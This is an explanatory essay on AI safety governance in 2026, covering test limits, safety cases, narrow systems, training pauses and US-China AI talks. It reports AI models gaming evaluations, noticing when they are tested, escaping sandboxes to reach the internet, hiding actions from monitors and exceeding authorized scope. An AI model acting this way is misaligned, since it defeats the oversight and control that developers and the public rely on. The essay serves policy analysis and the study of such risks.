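Cheating makes the results even harder to interpret. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model repeatedly found ways to score well without completing the tasks. METR's estimates of the model's time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, too wide a range to be useful.

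Tests are also bad at ruling out rare failures. If a model never fails in N independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that:

Failure rate < 3 ÷ N (approximately)

Showing that a model fails less than once in a million attempts would take about three million flawless trials. That might be feasible for short answers. For month-long projects, even 300 flawless trials would be a huge undertaking, and they would only show that the failure rate was below 1 percent.

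OpenAI tries to predict how a new model will behave by replaying about 1.3 million past conversations with it. OpenAI says the method can't detect behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Behaviour at that rate would occur 5,000 times in a billion messages. The replayed conversations also come from people talking to older models, so they can't show what attackers will try on the new one.

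Even a very large test can give misleading results if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude Opus 4.6 often remarked that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that its tests couldn't provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned.

### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. If the developer can't make that argument, the work stops, even if nobody has found a danger. Under a policy based on tests, by contrast, development usually continues unless a test finds something wrong.

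A company that wants to train a powerful model might claim that the model won't do serious harm outside the company during training. It could support this claim by arguing that the model is unlikely to attempt an attack, that it couldn't reach the internet if it did, and that monitors would catch it in time. Each of these needs its own evidence, such as the results of attempts to break out of the sandbox, the closed environment where the model runs.

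*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using safety cases for decisions to develop AI as well as to release it, because a model can escape or attack someone before it has any customers, as OpenAI's agents did in July. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called a full safety case an "aspirational north star" for this documentation and admitted that AI companies will struggle to be as rigorous as the aviation and nuclear industries.

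Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run should also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody responds to an urgent alert in time, training should pause automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that automated graders shouldn't see a model's written reasoning, since a model could learn to hide its intentions from a grader that did. The guidelines don't cover what a company does with the model after training.

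A safety case is only as reliable as the people who write and review it. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people responsible for it had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe and had missed the dangers that led to the crash. An AI company's managers have a much stronger reason to want a favourable answer, because cancelling a training run could mean losing their lead. A veto would be more convincing if someone outside the company also had one.

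The argument can also fail if the layers of protection share a weakness, as layers that rely on human reviewers often do. If one attack in 1,000 exploits a flaw that disables every layer, the chance of total failure can't fall below one in 1,000, however many layers there are. An AI that knows more about computer security than the people who wrote the safety case is well placed to find such a flaw.

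### Building limited systems

In May 2026, more than 100 participants from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They distinguished between a system's autonomy (how independently it acts), its generality (how many kinds of task it can do) and its intelligence (how well it does them). A system with high levels of all three is the hardest to control, so the participants recommend research on ways to keep at least one of them low. A TED-AI would be general and intelligent by definition, and companies would want it to be autonomous too.

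| Property to limit | Existing system that has little of it | How developers could limit it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Confine the AI to a sandbox and require approval for important actions | People slow the AI down, and it may escape |
| Generality | A self-driving car | Leave dangerous subjects out of training, or make the model "unlearn" them | Further training may restore the knowledge |
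| Intelligence | A robotic lawn mower | Use a model no more capable than the task requires | It can't do the hardest work |

Developers can deliberately keep an AI's abilities uneven by limiting its generality. A system that designs drugs brilliantly but knows nothing about computer networks would need help to break into one. However, the best current methods for making a model unlearn a subject can withstand only several hundred steps of training meant to restore that knowledge. Leaving text about the subject out of the training data works better. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that this made models over ten times more resistant to later learning about biological hazards than methods applied after training did.

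Even this may not work for long on an AI near the TED-AI threshold. A system that reasons better than any biologist may be able to work out some of what its developers omitted, especially if it can run experiments or search the internet. Companies could also connect narrow systems for programming, biology and planning, and end up with a quite general one.

Narrow systems can be very useful. AlphaFold has helped biologists worldwide, and people don't generally worry that it will resist being switched off. But much valuable work crosses fields. Someone running a drug trial has to understand biology, statistics and the law, and persuade hospitals to take part. With a set of narrow systems, people would have to combine the results themselves. This would keep people in charge, but it would give up much of the speed that makes companies want TED-AI.

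Limits on autonomy also slow work down. Suppose an AI can finish a job in ten minutes but needs six approvals from a person, each taking 20 minutes. The job now takes 130 minutes, and a competitor that skips the approvals can do 13 jobs in the same time. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi expects people to do everything they can to undo such restrictions. He argues that companies will remove a person who isn't contributing anything to the work.

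This objection is convincing where companies are free to choose, but rules can change what they choose. Airlines must put two pilots in every large passenger jet. One would be cheaper, but they can afford the second because their competitors have to do the same. Limits on AI could last for the same reason, if people agreed on them and checked that companies obeyed. Checking is probably easier in a hospital, which inspectors already visit, than in an AI company's own laboratory.

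Developers could also use limited systems to guard more capable ones. The Singapore participants suggest an AI that has no goals and only estimates how likely a proposed action is to break the rules. If the risk is too high, the action doesn't go ahead. Such a guard would have no reason to join a takeover, but it would have to be capable enough to understand what the stronger AI was doing.

### Slowing down near expert level

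If people can slow AI development only for a limited time, they should do it when the extra time is most useful, which may be just before or around the TED-AI threshold. Greenblatt discussed this idea in the Future of Life Institute's *Ryan Greenblatt on AI Control, Timelines, and Slowing Down Around Human-Level AI* (2024).

A pause just before the threshold may help safety research more than an earlier one, partly because researchers would be studying systems very similar to the ones they are worried about. Safety methods that work on today's models may not work on much more capable ones. AI could also do more of the research. Suppose a company has 200 safety researchers and AI currently doubles their output. A month's pause gives them the equivalent of 400 researcher-months. If AI near expert level multiplied their output by 20, the same pause would give them 4,000. This gain would come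 mainly in work that people can check, since more research is no help if nobody can tell whether it's right.

Waiting for that moment is risky, though. Progress may be at its fastest then, so a short delay in pausing would matter more. If AI research were moving at ten times its normal speed, a company that took two weeks to decide on a pause would make almost five months of ordinary progress before deciding. Tests that can't measure long tasks may not show that the moment has arrived. And a sufficiently uneven AI could become dangerously good at breaking into computers years before it reaches the threshold, so a pause timed for the threshold would come too late to address that danger.

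The most familiar objection to a pause is that rivals would keep going. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released new leading models within ten days of each other in November. A company that stopped alone for two months could easily fall behind, and the most careless company might end up with the most powerful AI. If all of them stopped together, their ranking wouldn't change, but each would have to trust that the others had stopped.

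Limits on large training runs are easier to verify than limits on some other AI work. The largest runs need data centers that use as much electricity as a city, which are hard to hide from satellites. Researchers are also working on chips that could prove to an outsider how much computing a company is doing without revealing its secrets, but the chips still need a lot of engineering, and someone would have to install them everywhere. Both methods would be much worse at detecting a better algorithm, or a company that used an existing model to design its successor. AI could therefore still progress a good deal under an agreement to stop large training runs.

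### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training in August, after the attack on Hugging Face. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources into safety. Later that month, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On September 12, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and for governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the general aim and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Only the other two steps would slow AI development, and neither company could carry them out alone.

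Eight days later, OpenAI had to stop training again because a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on October 1. The pause did little to slow AI down, since horizons take about ten times as long to double.

It did give OpenAI time to look for security holes. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and used them to escape sandboxes and reach the internet. They also found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI says agents could not trivially exploit any of the routes to the internet while hiding from its monitors.

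The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that an outside review by METR and Redwood Research also found serious problems, including a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed every such vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes. The review is good evidence for Amodei's first proposal, since outsiders found weaknesses in the system meant to catch a misbehaving AI.

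OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites the decision as an example of pacing and says the company has now introduced safety cases. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, about seven weeks after news of the shelving. Holding back a release protects the public from that model but doesn't necessarily slow research, because a company can still use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

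These pauses weaken the claim that competition makes any slowdown impossible. OpenAI paused twice and is still among the leaders. But the pauses were short, and both of OpenAI's followed failures that people had noticed. A company might not have such an obvious reason to pause before training a TED-AI.

On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord isn't limited to systems that surpass people. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding. An auditor could help check whether the companies keep their promises, but none of the promises limits how capable AI may become or how quickly.

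### Proposals since October

In November, OpenAI went further and proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before crossing each limit, and that the limits could rise as safeguards improved. To cross the first, a developer would have to show that it could reliably monitor the model's behaviour. Altman and his co-author Greg Brockman argued that people could lose control of even an AI that does what they intend if it far exceeded their understanding.

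OpenAI suggests defining the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word or piece of a word in a text:

Perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gives the right word a 25 percent chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. At 50 percent, its perplexity is 2.

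Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and any new text can be used to test it, so test material doesn't run out. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that the figures OpenAI published come from the company's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

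Perplexity is also an average, so it is a poor way to detect dangerous peaks in ability. If one word in 10,000 of the test text concerned computer security, and a new model doubled the probability it gave to each of those words, its perplexity would fall by less than 0.01%. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations, which would have to detect most of the uneven abilities.

The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. An earlier OpenAI plan for international standards was equally cautious. The company says in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely. But the standards wouldn't automatically create licences or mandatory reviews before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. Amodei presented proposals for legislation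 on the pace of development a few hours before OpenAI published its limits. InfoCom also reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. The company says the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, which would make it a different kind of pause from OpenAI's.

### The United States and China

A slowdown among American companies would be easier to defend if China took part. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments agreed in September to hold regular talks, with the next round due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which both governments also promise a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. The American government uses the term "super intelligence" in its statement, while the Chinese government uses "AI".

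Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, as saying that Xi called for keeping AI under human control. Human involvement could mean very little if officers have to approve AI recommendations faster than they can consider them.

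Before the summit, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two governments can't agree to stop at a certain level of ability if they measure it differently, so shared testing methods could be more useful for a slowdown than the incident channel, which helps only after something has gone wrong.

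But neither government has agreed to stop at any level. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology and won't allow anything that would stifle it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two countries still disagree over American restrictions on advanced AI chips. As long as the United States restricts those chips to stay ahead, China has reason to suspect that a joint limit would also serve to keep the United States ahead. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.
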